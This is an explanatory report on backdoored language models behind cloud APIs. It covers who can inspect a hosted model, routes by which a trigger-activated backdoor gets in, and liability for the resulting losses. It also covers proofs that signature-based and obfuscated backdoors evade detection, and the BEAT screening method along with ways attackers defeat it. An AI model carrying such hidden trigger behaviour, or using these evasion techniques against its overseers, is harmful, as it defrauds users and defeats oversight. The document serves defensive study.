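# Backdoored language models behind cloud APIs: what users can check and who is responsible

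## Who supplies a hosted language model, and what each party can see

A hosted language model is one that a company runs on its own servers and rents out over the internet. Many businesses that build on language models use hosted ones and never hold a copy. They send prompts to an inference API, an internet service that returns the model's output. Whoever holds the model's weights, the very large set of learned numbers that make it up, can run, inspect and alter the model. The company that sells access is the provider, whether or not it trained the model. A business that uses the provider's model in an application for its own customers is a builder.

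A backdoor is a hidden behaviour of a model or service that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a topic or a date. Otherwise, the model works as its buyers expect. When a hosted model has a backdoor, the application builder and its customers lose money, but only the provider can inspect the model.

Suppose a firm sells an assistant that reads incoming invoices and approves payments. The assistant runs on a hosted model, and the firm paid the model's provider $30,000 in fees over the past year. Normally the assistant holds any change of bank details for a person to check. Then an invoice arrives with new bank details and the phrase "settled under harvest terms" in white letters on a white page. The assistant approves it, and one of the firm's business customers pays $400,000 into a stranger's account. A private user of the same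 assistant loses personal files after it processes an invoice with the same phrase, and restoring them costs $3,000.

This attack differs from a prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction such as "approve this payment" in a document and an unaltered model follows it. Here the phrase contains no instruction. Someone had altered the model before the invoice arrived so that a meaningless phrase would trigger an approval. The two attacks can look the same to the firm. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a similar invented incident, in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. A prompt injection would explain the change, but so would corrupted training data, a tampered document store, a model update or weak controls on the payment tool.

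### One request, there and back

The user uploads the invoice and, a few seconds later, sees a result. That is all the user sees.

The builder's application sends the invoice to the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "hold any change of bank details for review". The builder writes those instructions, picks a model by name, keeps its own logs and decides what happens to the answer. Deciding what happens to the answer is its most powerful control, because a firm that never lets the model release a payment alone limits the damage from a backdoor without knowing anything about the weights.

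A builder may reach the provider through an intermediary, a reseller or router that passes requests and answers along. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption does not hide the contents from the router, because the builder's encrypted connection ends there and the router opens a second one to the provider. The router can therefore read the prompt, the answer and any passwords in the traffic. It can also change any of this text, and the builder cannot tell whether it has received the provider's answer or a substitute. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 routers in which 9 inserted malicious commands.

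The provider may add further instructions to the request on its servers. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the provider's instructions take precedence over the builder's, and the builder's over the user's, while most parties see only the instructions they wrote themselves. Asking the model to recite its instructions is not a reliable way to see the rest, because some providers tell their models to keep them confidential.

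The provider chooses which weights produce the answer, and it can change which model an API name refers to. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol". Providers also retire versions, and OpenAI gives notice periods so that customers can test a replacement first. But providers can change models without notice, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun count these silent updates among the main obstacles to reproducing an incident from outside. If, a month later, the invoice firm resubmits the invoice that caused the incident and the assistant now holds it for review, the firm has learned very little, because a different model may have answered.

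OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. A customer who notices the missing $400,000 when closing the quarter's books may find that the provider has already deleted its copy. The customer's own logs would then be the main record of the prompts and responses.

| | End user | Builder | Intermediary | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's system prompt | no access | writes it | sees it, can change it | sees it, can change it |
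| Provider's own instructions | no access | no access | no access | writes them |
| Weights | no access | no access | no access | holds them, can change them |
| Training data | no access | no access | no access | holds it only if it trained the model |
| Logs | own history in the application | own logs | own traffic records | server logs |
| Model version | what the builder discloses | asks for a name | can ask for a different one | decides which weights run |
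| Answer | sees the final result | sees it, can change or block it | sees it, can change it | produces it |

Providers may know less than the right-hand column suggests. A provider that hosts another company's model may hold the weights without ever having seen the training data, and even a provider that trained the model may not know what is in it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why the business at the end of a supply chain may never learn of a risk created earlier in it. A supplier may keep quiet for commercial reasons or may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when two suppliers' components are combined. The paper concludes that no single party has a complete picture of how the system works. The supplier's own ignorance is a particular problem with backdoors, because a victim who assumes that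 the provider must have known will often be wrong.

### Levels of access

Black-box access means seeing only a model's output text. Grey-box access adds output probabilities, which the model computes for each candidate for the next piece of text. White-box access means seeing the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses similar definitions, though its "grey-box" category covers many kinds of partial access. It also adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and internal test results.

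Probabilities are useful to testers because they show when an input has almost changed a model's answer. A model that chooses "hold" over "approve" with 99.9 percent probability will usually print the same word as one that does so with 51 percent. A tester who sees the probabilities can notice that an odd phrase has moved the model most of the way to "approve", while one who sees only the text has to find the exact input that changes the word.

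Terms for levels of access are not used consistently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call an investigator grey-box if they have the application's logs and prompts but not the model's weights. By that definition, the invoice firm is a grey-box investigator of its own product. But the firm can see at most output probabilities from the model inside that product, and if its provider doesn't return them, its view of the model is black-box.

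### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose the firm tested the assistant before launch by running 10,000 past invoices through it, and every change of bank details reached a person. That is a decent result, because zero failures in 10,000 independent trials gives 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

The guarantee from testing covers only invoices drawn from the same pile as the test invoices. A thief can write an invoice containing the trigger phrase, and the model could fail on it 100 percent of the time even if it never fails on anyone else's. More tests of the same kind help against ordinary mistakes but hardly at all against a backdoor, because its designer has every reason to choose a trigger that never appears in normal traffic, where it would give the backdoor away.

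The firm cannot practically find the phrase by trying every possibility. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10 million billion four-word phrases, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take more than 300,000 years. The firm also does not know that the trigger has four words, or that it is a phrase at all. It could be a supplier's name combined with a date. Casper and colleagues point out that the space of inputs is so large that black-box evaluators have to guess which ones are relevant, which makes their methods unreliable at finding failures, including backdoors, that typical test sets do not cover. A tester who has the weights can do better than guess, for example by computing which small changes to an input push the model hardest towards a bad answer. Screening live requests for triggers is a separate task, which a builder can attempt through the API alone, without examining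 the model beforehand.

### Four routes to the same loss

The provider may plant the backdoor itself. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a "visibility gap", meaning that clients cannot independently verify that a provider runs the model they agreed on. A dishonest provider could therefore quietly downgrade the service, build in biases or implant a backdoor. An invoice firm cannot rule this out from what it sees from outside, so the possibility counts even though a provider with a large business to lose has little to gain from robbing the firm's customers.

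An insider who can alter the weights or the training process, such as an engineer, may insert a backdoor against the provider's wishes. The provider may be as unaware of it as its customers are.

An outsider may also corrupt the training data without access to the provider's systems, which is called poisoning. The attacker puts chosen examples where the developer will collect them, and when the developer trains the model on them, it learns a behaviour the developer did not intend. In the invoice case, the examples might pair the harvest phrase with approvals.

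In the remaining case, the model is clean and an intermediary alters the traffic. The provider's servers return "hold", and the router changes it to "approve" whenever the phrase occurs in the request. Xie and colleagues list this kind of conditional tampering, triggered by a keyword, a tool name or a request count, and note that an auditor who sends a finite set of probes sees only harmless behaviour. Examining the weights would not reveal the backdoor either, because it is in the service around the model.

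The firm sees an approved invoice and an angry customer however the backdoor got in. Once it knows the trigger phrase, it can test the router by sending the invoice straight to the provider. If the assistant still approves the invoice, the router is probably not to blame. If the assistant holds it, either the router was at fault or the provider has changed the model in the meantime. Telling the other routes apart requires records of who trained what, and on which data, because examining the weights may reveal that a backdoor exists but not how it got there.

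Responsibility can depend on how the backdoor got in. A provider that plants one has done a deliberate wrong. If a rogue engineer planted it, the question is whether the employer is responsible for someone who acted against it. If it came from poisoned data, the question is how carefully the developer should have checked that data. If it came through a malicious router, responsibility may depend on who chose the router, which will often have been the builder.

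### Contract, negligence, strict liability and recourse

The business customer has a contract with the invoice firm, and the firm has one with the provider, but the customer normally has no contract with the provider and so cannot sue it for breach. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report to the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, describes legal systems that let an outsider rely on someone else's contract if the outsider was foreseeably close to one of the contracting parties and exposed to the danger in a similar way, as a family member or guest would be. The report also says that contracts usually limit what a party owes. If the provider's contract capped its liability at a year's fees of $30,000, the firm could recover only that much of a $400,000 loss.

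Negligence is liability for carelessness, and it needs no contract. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, the victim must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. Each of these is hard to prove here. The victim has to show what the provider did wrong in a training process that the victim has never seen, and courts tend to be more reluctant about purely financial losses than about physical injury or property damage. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks opacity need not defeat a claim: if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone. The inference is weaker for the invoice, because running a red light points fairly directly to a fault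 in the car, whereas a wrongly approved payment could result from a careless provider, a careful provider with a criminal on its staff, or a router that neither victim has heard of.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless. The best-known form is product liability, which makes the seller or maker of a defective product pay if the defect caused the injury. Victims would then not have to prove that the provider trained the model carelessly, which is the hardest thing to show. They must still show that there was a defect and that it caused their loss, and a court must first accept that a model behind an API is a product. The kind of loss also matters. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found no agreement across Europe that destroying data counts as property damage, so even the private user's $3,000 claim for lost files is uncertain.

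Recourse is the right of a party that has paid a victim to recover the money from another party in the chain. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies explains that when several parties are liable for the same harm, the victim can usually demand the whole sum from any one of them. The party that pays can then claim from each of the others only the share that other party owes. Suppose the firm pays its customer $400,000 and a court finds the provider three-quarters responsible. The firm can claim $300,000 from the provider, unless their contract prevents it. But the firm must first prove the provider's share, with the same logs and black-box view of the model that it had on the day of the loss. To help victims with a similar problem of proof, the expert group proposed that if several companies supply parts of one commercial and technological unit, and the victim can show that one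 of the parts caused the harm but not which one, each company should be liable for the full amount.

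## A proof that questioning a model cannot reveal every backdoor

The invoice firm's 10,000 test invoices missed the harvest phrase because none contained it. In 2022 four researchers proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, some backdoors cannot be found with any practical set of questions, however well chosen.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts with the example of a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, here "approve" and "refuse". The classifier does well on past applications that the bank had kept back for testing. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing small details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. Through a paid "profile-cleaning" service, it tells customers which details to change.

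The paper defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. Backdoor trains the model and returns it with a secret backdoor key. Activate uses the key to slightly change any input so that the model gives the answer the key's holder wants. Snoogle runs Backdoor once, before delivery, and Activate each time a customer pays.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the models that Backdoor produces from honestly trained models. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. The test may do slightly better than a coin toss, but its advantage must shrink faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the parameter. The guarantee can hold against testers with black-box access or, more strongly, white-box access. A builder who uses a model through an inference API has only black-box access,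 so the weaker guarantee is enough to prevent the builder from efficiently detecting the backdoor.

### How a signature hides a trigger

The paper first describes a backdoor that uses a simple checksum. The checksum divides the numbers in an application into 128 groups and records whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative values, which gives a pattern of 128 bits. Snoogle chooses a secret pattern and adds a small piece of network that checks for it. If the pattern matches, the added piece overrides the answer. Otherwise, the original model's answer stands. Someone who knows the pattern can produce it in any application by changing at most one number per group.

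Someone who doesn't know the pattern has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of hitting it with each query, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. A trillion random queries would take almost 32 years at a thousand a second and have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of hitting it. The harvest phrase is much easier to guess. A trillion random four-word phrases from a 10,000-word vocabulary would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it.

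The checksum pattern works like a password, but anyone who reads the network or collects enough triggered inputs can work it out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace it with a digital signature. A private key makes signatures, and a public key checks them. Someone with only the public key cannot sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Snoogle puts the public key in the model and keeps the private one. The model reads one part of each application as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that the message specifies. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original model.

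The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a tester has a program that can tell the two models apart by asking questions. The models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so the program must have submitted such an input without having the private key. Anyone could then use the program to forge signatures, which the scheme is supposed to prevent. This argument doesn't depend on how the program chooses its questions, so it also covers detection methods that nobody has invented yet.

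Output probabilities don't help either, because an almost valid signature leaves every probability the same as in the original model. An auditor who can read the weights might well notice the signature check, since the construction doesn't hide it, but still could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

The signature also makes the backdoor non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key make new ones. The harvest phrase is replicable because anyone who notices the white text can paste it into another invoice. With a signature, the thief's invoice might carry a long reference number valid only for that invoice. If the provider had not changed the model, the firm could resubmit the same invoice and watch the assistant approve it again. But if the signature covered the amount and the firm changed the amount to investigate, the assistant would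 behave normally, and the firm might reasonably conclude that the approval was a one-off error.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has every weight and the training data, though only for a narrow class of models. Their main case is a method called Random Fourier Features. Each feature multiplies the input's numbers by random weights, adds the results and a random shift together, treats the total as a number of full turns, and takes its cosine. Training sets only how much each feature counts towards a final sum, whose sign decides between "approve" and "refuse".

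The dishonest supplier tampers only with the random weights. An honest supplier draws them from a bell curve. The dishonest one first picks a secret list of numbers as the key, then draws weights that look like the same noise but contain a hidden pattern. Multiplying a feature's weights by the key and adding up the results almost always gives a number very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. Adding the key to an application therefore shifts the input to every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, a feature with a total of 0.1 turns has a cosine of 0.81, and adding 2.5 turns changes it to −0.81. Because all the features reverse, the final sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

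Spotting the regularity without the key is at least as hard as some well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that at least one of two such problems is too hard for any efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy, because anyone who has both the original and the changed version of an application can subtract one from the other to get the key.

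In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction with ordinary Python libraries. Their backdoored model was right 68.8 percent of the time on clean data, against 68.4 percent for a clean model. At first, adding the key to inputs reversed only 87 percent of predictions. After they tightened one parameter, it reversed at least 99.8 percent, while a random false key did no better than chance. Six statistical tests of the model's weights and behaviour found no difference from a clean model. These tests are limited evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because a determined adversary could try others, and Collins and colleagues did not check whether the lattice problem is hard at the small sizes they used. The experiment does show that the mechanism works and can be built without special cryptographic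 tools. They also point out that the attacker adds the same key every time, so someone who keeps the inputs might notice the same change recurring in unrelated ones.

Both results rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions, and AI has recently challenged assumptions of this kind. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their unreleased models had helped to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic had separately published quantum algorithms for a family of lattice problems, but *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that these do not break lattice-based cryptography. The signature result is the more secure of the two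 because it needs only some secure signature scheme, so an attacker could switch to another if one were broken. The cosine construction would lose its guarantee if someone found an efficient solution to the lattice problems it relies on.

### From loan classifiers to language models

The 2022 proof shows that undetectable backdoors can exist but gives no reason to think they are common. Michael Kim, who co-wrote the proof, says in BINUS's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that the result does not mean all machine-learning algorithms have backdoors, only that they could.

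The theorem also assumes an attacker who builds the model or can edit it. This could be a dishonest provider or an insider with enough access, but not an outsider who can only slip examples into the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning the training data would probably not be undetectable in their white-box sense, because existing statistical defences can pick up traces of them. A provider whose training data has been poisoned therefore has a better chance of finding the backdoor than the theorem alone would suggest.

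The loan classifier takes a list of numbers and gives one of two answers, while the invoice assistant reads and writes text. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to language models. The attacker combines an honest model and a malicious one in a single program, which checks each prompt for a trigger and uses the malicious model if it finds one. The trigger is a secret code hidden in the prompt's wording. For example, a correct spelling could stand for 0 and a common typo for 1, so an invoice with 128 suitable words could carry a 128-bit code.

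The attacker then obfuscates the whole program, which means rewriting it so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works. The check compares a scrambled version of the code in the prompt with a number stored in the program. If the attacker made that number by scrambling a secret code, that code opens the backdoor. If the number is random, almost certainly no code matches it and the malicious model can never run. Nobody can efficiently tell the two kinds of number apart, so nobody can efficiently tell whether the program has a working backdoor.

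This proof needs stronger assumptions. It requires a form of obfuscation that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls impractical, and a reliable way of hiding codes in text, which Kalavasis and colleagues assume rather than build. It also compares the backdoored model with one from an honest supplier that obfuscates its models too. An auditor who expected ordinary weights and received an obfuscated program would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

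| Backdoor | Source | Stays hidden from a tester with | Can an observer copy the trigger? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check in any classifier | Goldwasser and colleagues | queries | no | secure signatures exist |
| Tampered random weights in a one-layer cosine network | Goldwasser and colleagues | queries and weights | yes | lattice problems are hard |
| Obfuscated neural-network classifier | Kalavasis and colleagues | queries and weights | no | strong obfuscation exists |
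| Obfuscated language model | Kalavasis and colleagues | queries and weights | yes, and a version that prevents this is an open problem | strong obfuscation and hidden codes in text exist |

The theory of backdoors that survive inspection of the weights is still far from practice for large pre-trained models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that the 2022 white-box result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The weights of pre-trained models have no such known distribution to compare against.

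### Why a host doesn't need any of this

These constructions are difficult mostly because the developer has to hand over the model. Snoogle has to deliver its classifier to the bank, so the backdoor has to be inside it. Kalavasis and colleagues consider a much simpler backdoor, a program that checks the input for a password and otherwise runs the normal model. They reject it because anyone who reads the code will see both the check and the password.

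The invoice firm cannot read the server's code. Its provider, or an insider there, could leave the model unchanged and add a few lines that make the server return "approve" whenever a request carries a valid signature. The 2022 argument also applies here, because it depends only on when the answers differ, not on where the signature is checked. The model's weights would be clean, as with a tampering router. To rule this out, the firm would need proof of what the server ran rather than a test of the model.

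### Remedies that don't require finding the backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier could prove mathematically that it had run the agreed training algorithm. But a supplier can plant their cosine backdoor while following that algorithm faithfully, by tampering only with the random numbers, so the proof has to cover those too. The customer could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. A more serious problem is that the method suits a customer who knows exactly what training it wants and is only renting computers. A builder that uses a hosted language model is buying the provider's choices about data and training, so it has no agreed training procedure to check against.

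A bank that holds the weights could also train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. The paper shows how a supplier can prevent this by placing three copies of the network side by side and using the majority vote of their outputs. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same. Because gradient descent, the usual training method, relies on small weight changes that alter the output, it leaves the network as it was.

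The remaining proposal is to add noise when the model is used. The bank asks about many slightly altered copies of each application and averages the answers. This requires only queries and works whatever the model contains. If answers range from −1 to 1, an attacker's change to the application can move the average by at most about 3.8 times the size of the change divided by the size of the noise. Noise forty times as large as the change therefore limits the movement to less than 0.1. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The accuracy guarantee also assumes that similar inputs should get similar answers. This is plausible for a loan applicant's income but false for a bank account number, because one wrong digit sends the money to someone else.

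Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that in some cases a user can weaken or remove a backdoor through queries alone, without detecting it. The user works out the answer to one question from the model's answers to other, randomised questions. If the correct answer were a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, for example, a user could add random numbers to the input, query the model on the result and on the random numbers alone, and subtract the second answer from the first. Neither query would contain the trigger. This method depends on the correct answers having a suitable mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that the answers to a question like "should this invoice be paid?" have one.

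*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) describes a more general limit. It studies attackers whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With limited computing power, defending against such an attacker is easier than learning the model's task from scratch. But defence is impossible for classes of models rich enough to support obfuscation.

### What a duty to test could require

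Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a planted backdoor, because testing will not remove that risk. They do not claim that the user loses the right to compensation, which is what "assuming a risk" can mean in law. Their conclusion leaves open who should pay when harm occurs.

Suppose the customer who lost $400,000 argues that the invoice firm should have tested more. Against a signature backdoor, the firm would have a complete answer, because a trillion more test invoices would have made no practical difference. A duty to find every backdoor by querying a model would be impossible to fulfil. But the harvest phrase was not a signature backdoor, so the firm cannot use this defence. A fixed phrase is a cruder trigger that no proof shows to be undetectable, and practical detectors that screen incoming requests might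 have caught it. If such a detector was cheap and well known at the time, the 2022 theorem does not excuse the firm for not using one.

The theorem also makes it harder to defend a firm that relied only on testing. A builder that knows tests cannot rule out a backdoor has more reason not to let the model release payments on its own. A court could reasonably give more weight to the firm's failure to confirm new bank details by phone than to the number of test invoices it ran.

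A provider has a weaker case than a user for saying that detection is impossible, because it has the weights and the server code, and the signature construction does not hide a backdoor from someone who can read them. The white-box results concern one-layer networks and obfuscated programs, so a provider of an ordinary language model can't cite them as a reason for not looking. Looking may still find nothing, and no current test can support a certificate that a model "has no backdoors". A useful certificate would list the triggers the testers tried, the number of queries they made and the access they had.

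## BEAT: detecting triggers in incoming requests through the API alone

Questioning a model in advance may never reveal a rare trigger, but an attacker has to send the trigger to use it, so a builder can screen each request as it arrives. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a screening method called BEAT, which needs only an inference API that returns text. BEAT checks one request at a time and does not determine whether the model as a whole is backdoored. Whole-model tests can also work from text alone. The method in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) found backdoors in five of six models, though about four in five individual tests missed them.

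### A publisher that offers an API and keeps the weights

Yi and colleagues assume that an attacker trains a model with a backdoor and puts it on a cloud platform such as Hugging Face, where builders can query it but not download it. The model is good at something builders want, such as a particular language. A builder tests it, sees it refuse harmful requests, and puts it in an application. The attacker then sends the application a request containing the trigger, like any other customer using it.

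The trigger switches off the model's refusals. Developers train language models to decline requests for things like malware. This model declines them too, but when a request contains the trigger, it does whatever the rest of the request asks. Yi and colleagues call this "backdoor unalignment". The harvest phrase always produces the same wrong answer, but here the output varies with the request, so a builder can't search for one fixed sentence.

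In this scenario, the attacker wants the builder to take the blame. The builder released the application and is responsible for what it shows people. Yi and colleagues think the publisher should bear some responsibility too, but point out that the publisher may be anonymous or may not care about the legal consequences.

### How BEAT works

A trigger that switches off refusals also affects any harmful request that the builder adds to the prompt, and BEAT uses this to detect triggers. The builder puts a harmful request, called a probe, in front of the user's text and checks whether the model still refuses the probe. One probe in the paper asks for a program to break into a government database. The model nearly always refuses the probe when the user's text has no trigger, even if that text is harmful. When the text contains the trigger, the model often starts to comply. A harmless probe would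 not reveal the trigger, because the model answers harmless questions in much the same way with or without it.

The first step is to choose a probe that the model reliably refuses. Yi and colleagues took ten candidates and sampled ten replies to each. A small language model turned each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the reply's meaning. The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The most consistent candidate is the one with the smallest average distance between its replies. A builder still needs to read the replies to check that they are refusals, because a model that always complied in the same words would also look consistent.

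The builder stores ten replies to the chosen probe. When a request arrives, the builder joins it to the probe and samples ten more replies. The builder needs only the first ten tokens (words or parts of words) of each reply, because refusals usually come at the start. In Yi and colleagues' tests, longer samples made detection slightly worse because they included the model's varying explanations for refusing.

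BEAT then measures how far the second set of replies has moved from the first, using the earth mover's distance. Imagine that each stored reply is a pile holding a tenth of the earth, and each new reply is a hole of the same size. Moving earth costs the amount moved times the distance, and the score is the lowest total cost of filling every hole. With K replies in each set, the formula is:

EMD = min Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ fᵢⱼ = 1/K for each i, Σᵢ fᵢⱼ = 1/K for each j, and every fᵢⱼ ≥ 0

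Here dᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between stored reply i and new reply j, and fᵢⱼ is the amount of earth moved between them. The minimum is over all possible ways of moving it.

Suppose all ten stored replies are the same refusal, and a compliant reply is at distance 0.9 from it. If eight of the ten new replies comply and the other two repeat the refusal, eight tenths of the earth moves a distance of 0.9, so the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If only one complies, the score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With a threshold of 0.2, BEAT would flag the first request and let the second through. Real refusals vary in wording, so even harmless requests usually score a little above zero.

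To set the threshold, the builder scores about a hundred harmless requests and picks the value that 95 percent of them stay below. Yi and colleagues tested BEAT with this kind of threshold on other requests. On one model, it caught every triggered request and wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless ones. On another, it caught 99 to 100 percent of triggered requests and wrongly flagged 7 to 8 percent of harmless ones.

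Each check requires about 100 output tokens. On the researchers' hardware, generating ten replies together took 0.67 seconds. A builder whose API returns only one reply per call would have to send the whole invoice ten times and probably pay for its tokens each time.

### Results on 2024 models

Yi and colleagues planted backdoors in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a small Llama 3.1 model and a small Mistral model. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 150 examples, 50 of which paired a harmful request containing a trigger with a compliant answer. The triggers were the word "SUDO", a phrase of three invented words, and a passage of Shakespeare. They also tested five versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had backdoored by corrupting the feedback used to train it.

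BEAT's average AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 99.6 percent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered request scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would get 50 percent. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5 percent of clean requests, BEAT caught every triggered request in these tests.

The paper compares BEAT with three older methods. ONION deletes each word in turn and measures how much more natural the text becomes, since a strange trigger word makes a sentence less natural. Deletion also removes one word at a time but checks whether the model's answer changes, so a 200-word invoice needs 200 extra queries. Paraphrase translates the request into German and back, which may destroy the trigger, and compares the model's answers to the two versions. The table shows the share of triggered requests each method caught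 on Llama 3.1 at a 5 percent false positive rate, using one of the paper's two collections of harmful requests.

| Trigger | ONION | Deletion | Paraphrase | BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 4% | 40% | 56% | 100% |
| Three invented words | 62% | 28% | 24% | 100% |
| Passage of Shakespeare | 71% | 18% | 99% | 100% |

Unlike the older methods, BEAT relies on a trigger's effect rather than its appearance, but it needs the trigger to still work after the builder puts a probe in front of it. When Yi and colleagues used a sentence structure as the trigger, the AUROC fell to 93.7 percent with one probe and 96.5 percent with three. The older methods reached at most 76 percent. A signature backdoor of the kind described in the 2022 proof could be even harder to detect. If the signature covered the entire prompt, adding a probe would invalidate it and the model would behave normally. This is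 an inference from the two designs, and Yi and colleagues did not test it.

A 5 percent false positive rate means 5,000 false alarms in 100,000 harmless requests. If there were also ten attacks and BEAT caught them all, only 1 in 501 alarms would be real. A person spending two minutes on each alarm would need about 167 hours to check them all. The firm could raise the threshold, but the tests used too few harmless requests to show whether BEAT could work at a lower false positive rate, such as 1 in 1,000. Those requests were ordinary chat messages, so a firm that processes invoices would have to reset the threshold using its own invoices.

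The tested models are several generations older than the leading hosted models of late 2026. They include GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, on which Yi and colleagues also got AUROCs above 99 percent. Some providers also use separate filters to block harmful prompts before they reach the model. If a filter blocked every prompt containing the probe, the refusal would be the same with and without a trigger, so BEAT's score would stay near zero. This is a prediction based on how BEAT works, and Yi and colleagues did not test it.

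### Attackers who prepare for BEAT, and later tests

Yi and colleagues tried several ways to evade BEAT. Training the backdoored model to hide its change in behaviour made BEAT less accurate, but it also weakened the backdoor. When the AUROC fell to 80 percent, the trigger worked only 15 percent of the time. An attack that delayed the change until later in the reply cut the AUROC to 47 percent. When BEAT sampled 50 tokens instead of 10, the AUROC rose back to 96 percent.

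Other researchers have had much worse results with BEAT. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested it on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger made the model mislabel text, such as by marking a favourable film review as negative, and did not affect refusals. The trigger worked every time, but BEAT caught only 0 to 2 percent of triggered requests at a 5 percent false positive rate.

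BEAT also caught only 0 to 2 percent of triggered requests when Li and colleagues tested backdoors that do switch off refusals. This is weaker evidence against BEAT, because some of the backdoored models were poor test cases. One complied with nearly all harmful requests even without the trigger, so it had no reliable refusals for a probe to use. On another, the backdoor's measured success rate ranged from 2 to 84 percent across experiments in the same study. Still, a builder would not know in advance whether its own model suited BEAT. On two models, triggered requests nearly always scored lower than clean ones, the reverse of the pattern BEAT relies on.

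The models' small size does not explain every failure. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that got past all seven defences tested, including BEAT, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Why BEAT would not have saved the invoice firm

BEAT would almost certainly have missed the harvest phrase, because the phrase makes the assistant approve a payment but does not change its refusals. The model would refuse to write a hacking program with or without the phrase, so the score would stay near zero. This follows from BEAT's design, and Li and colleagues' experiment with wrong labels supports it.

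Yi and colleagues left out backdoors that cause a specific error because, they argue, such an error affects at most the person who sent the request, who is the attacker. That may be true of a chatbot, but an error in an application that handles other people's money can harm someone else. In the invoice case, the thief sends the request and the firm's customer loses $400,000.

The firm could try to adapt BEAT by replacing the harmful probe request with an invoice that has changed bank details and that the assistant always holds. It would put this invoice in front of each incoming one and ask for a decision on the first invoice only. If the decision changed from "hold" to "approve", something in the second invoice would have caused it. None of these studies tests this idea, and it would fail if the backdoor affected only the invoice that contained the trigger phrase.

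BEAT may also fail against a hostile provider. When an attacker knew the exact probe while training the backdoor, BEAT's AUROC fell to 43 percent, worse than chance. Yi and colleagues reply that the builder can keep the probe secret and change it at random. That works against an outsider who poisoned the training data, or a publisher who uploaded a model to someone else's platform and can't see the traffic. But a provider that runs its own servers sees every prompt, so it could notice the same kind of harmful sentence in front of one customer's requests and return a refusal whenever it appeared. This objection, too, is an inference from how APIs work, not an experimental result.

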